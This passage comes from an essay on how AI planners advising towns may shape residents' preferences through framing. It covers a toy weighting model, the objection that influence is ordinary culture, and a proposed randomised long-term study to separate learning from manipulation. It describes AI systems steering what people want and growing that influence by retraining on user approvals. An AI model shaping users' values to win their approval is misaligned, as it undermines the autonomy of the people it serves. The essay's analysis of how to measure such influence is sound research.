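Suppose a town today scores the barrier at 40 and relocation at 60, but after 20 years of wording that favours the barrier, it would score them at 70 and 30. If the later scores get a weight of w and today's get the rest, the barrier wins when w is above one-third. If stronger wording moved the later scores to 90 and 10, the barrier would win when w is above one-fifth. The planner could therefore influence the weighted average by changing the town's later scores. The town could give less weight to values the planner had shaped, but it would need to know which those were.

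Those who favour the town's later preferences can argue that residents know more by then, having lived behind the barrier, paid for its upkeep and watched it in storms. Those who favour the earlier preferences can argue that the earlier town asked for help, and that satisfaction the planner has produced can't show that the planner helped. Both points matter, but neither shows how much of a given change in preferences came from experience and how much from the planner's wording.

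### Is this just how culture works?

A sceptic could reply that parents, teachers, neighbours and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and that few adults want to be ruled by what they wanted at 15. Qiu and colleagues accept that influence from a language model isn't automatically harmful or irreversible. Carroll and colleagues add that influence can be the whole point of an AI tutor or therapist. On this view, a town that comes to like barriers over 20 years has changed its preferences in the ordinary way.

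This is a good reason not to treat every change as damage, but it doesn't show that the new influence resembles the old ones. Neighbours and teachers disagree with one another, whereas thousands of towns may hear from one planner. Television networks and textbook publishers also reached huge audiences, though, so scale alone isn't new. The strongest reason for treating AI planners differently is that approvals feed back into their training, whereas a teacher doesn't usually rewrite a lesson according to which sentences won the most agreement. This feedback could make the planners' influence grow as people's preferences shift.

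The cause of a change in preferences matters more than whether the change is called learning. A town that came to favour barriers because its own barrier held in three storms would have changed its mind under any accurate description of the options, whereas a town that came to favour them because it read the word "protects" 200 times would not have.

### What long-term measurement would show

To tell these apart, researchers could randomly assign many towns to one of two long-term framings. One group's planner would always report how many households each option protects, and the other's would report how many it leaves exposed, with the same facts available to both. Every few years, each town would also fill in a form that gives both figures, has no default and includes the options the planner left out.

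| If the cause is | The researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Inertia | Different choices in the two groups, but the same answers on the blank form |
| A preference that fades | Different answers, with a gap that shrinks once both groups get the same wording |
| A lasting preference | A gap that remains for years after the wording changes |
| Learning from events | Both groups moving the same way, whatever wording they read |
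| An adaptive preference | Low ratings for an option missing from the menu, which recover after it returns |
| Feedback through training | A gap that grows faster after each planner is retrained on its own group's approvals |

Such a study would need to follow many people for years. In the toy model, five years of pushing produces a shift of 2.3 points if 5% fades each year and 2.5 points if 1% does. Researchers would need over a million people for each fading rate to detect that difference reliably. The difference would be easier to detect if they stopped the push after five years and waited ten more. The shifts would then be 1.4 and 2.2 points, and about 50,000 people for each rate would be enough.

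Existing trials are far shorter than decades. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Long-term Measurements* that last three to 12 weeks. They note that participants drop out, and that people who know researchers are recording their conversations may behave differently. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised studies on their own users, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. A company can randomise at the necessary scale, but it would be testing whether its own product changes people's values, and users would need to know about the experiment and be able to leave it.

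A single council can't run such a trial, but every few years, before seeing any plan, it could write down how it would weigh the number of households protected against the safety of the most exposed ones. If its answer changed, it would need to compare itself with towns that used a different planner, or none, before concluding that the planner caused the change.
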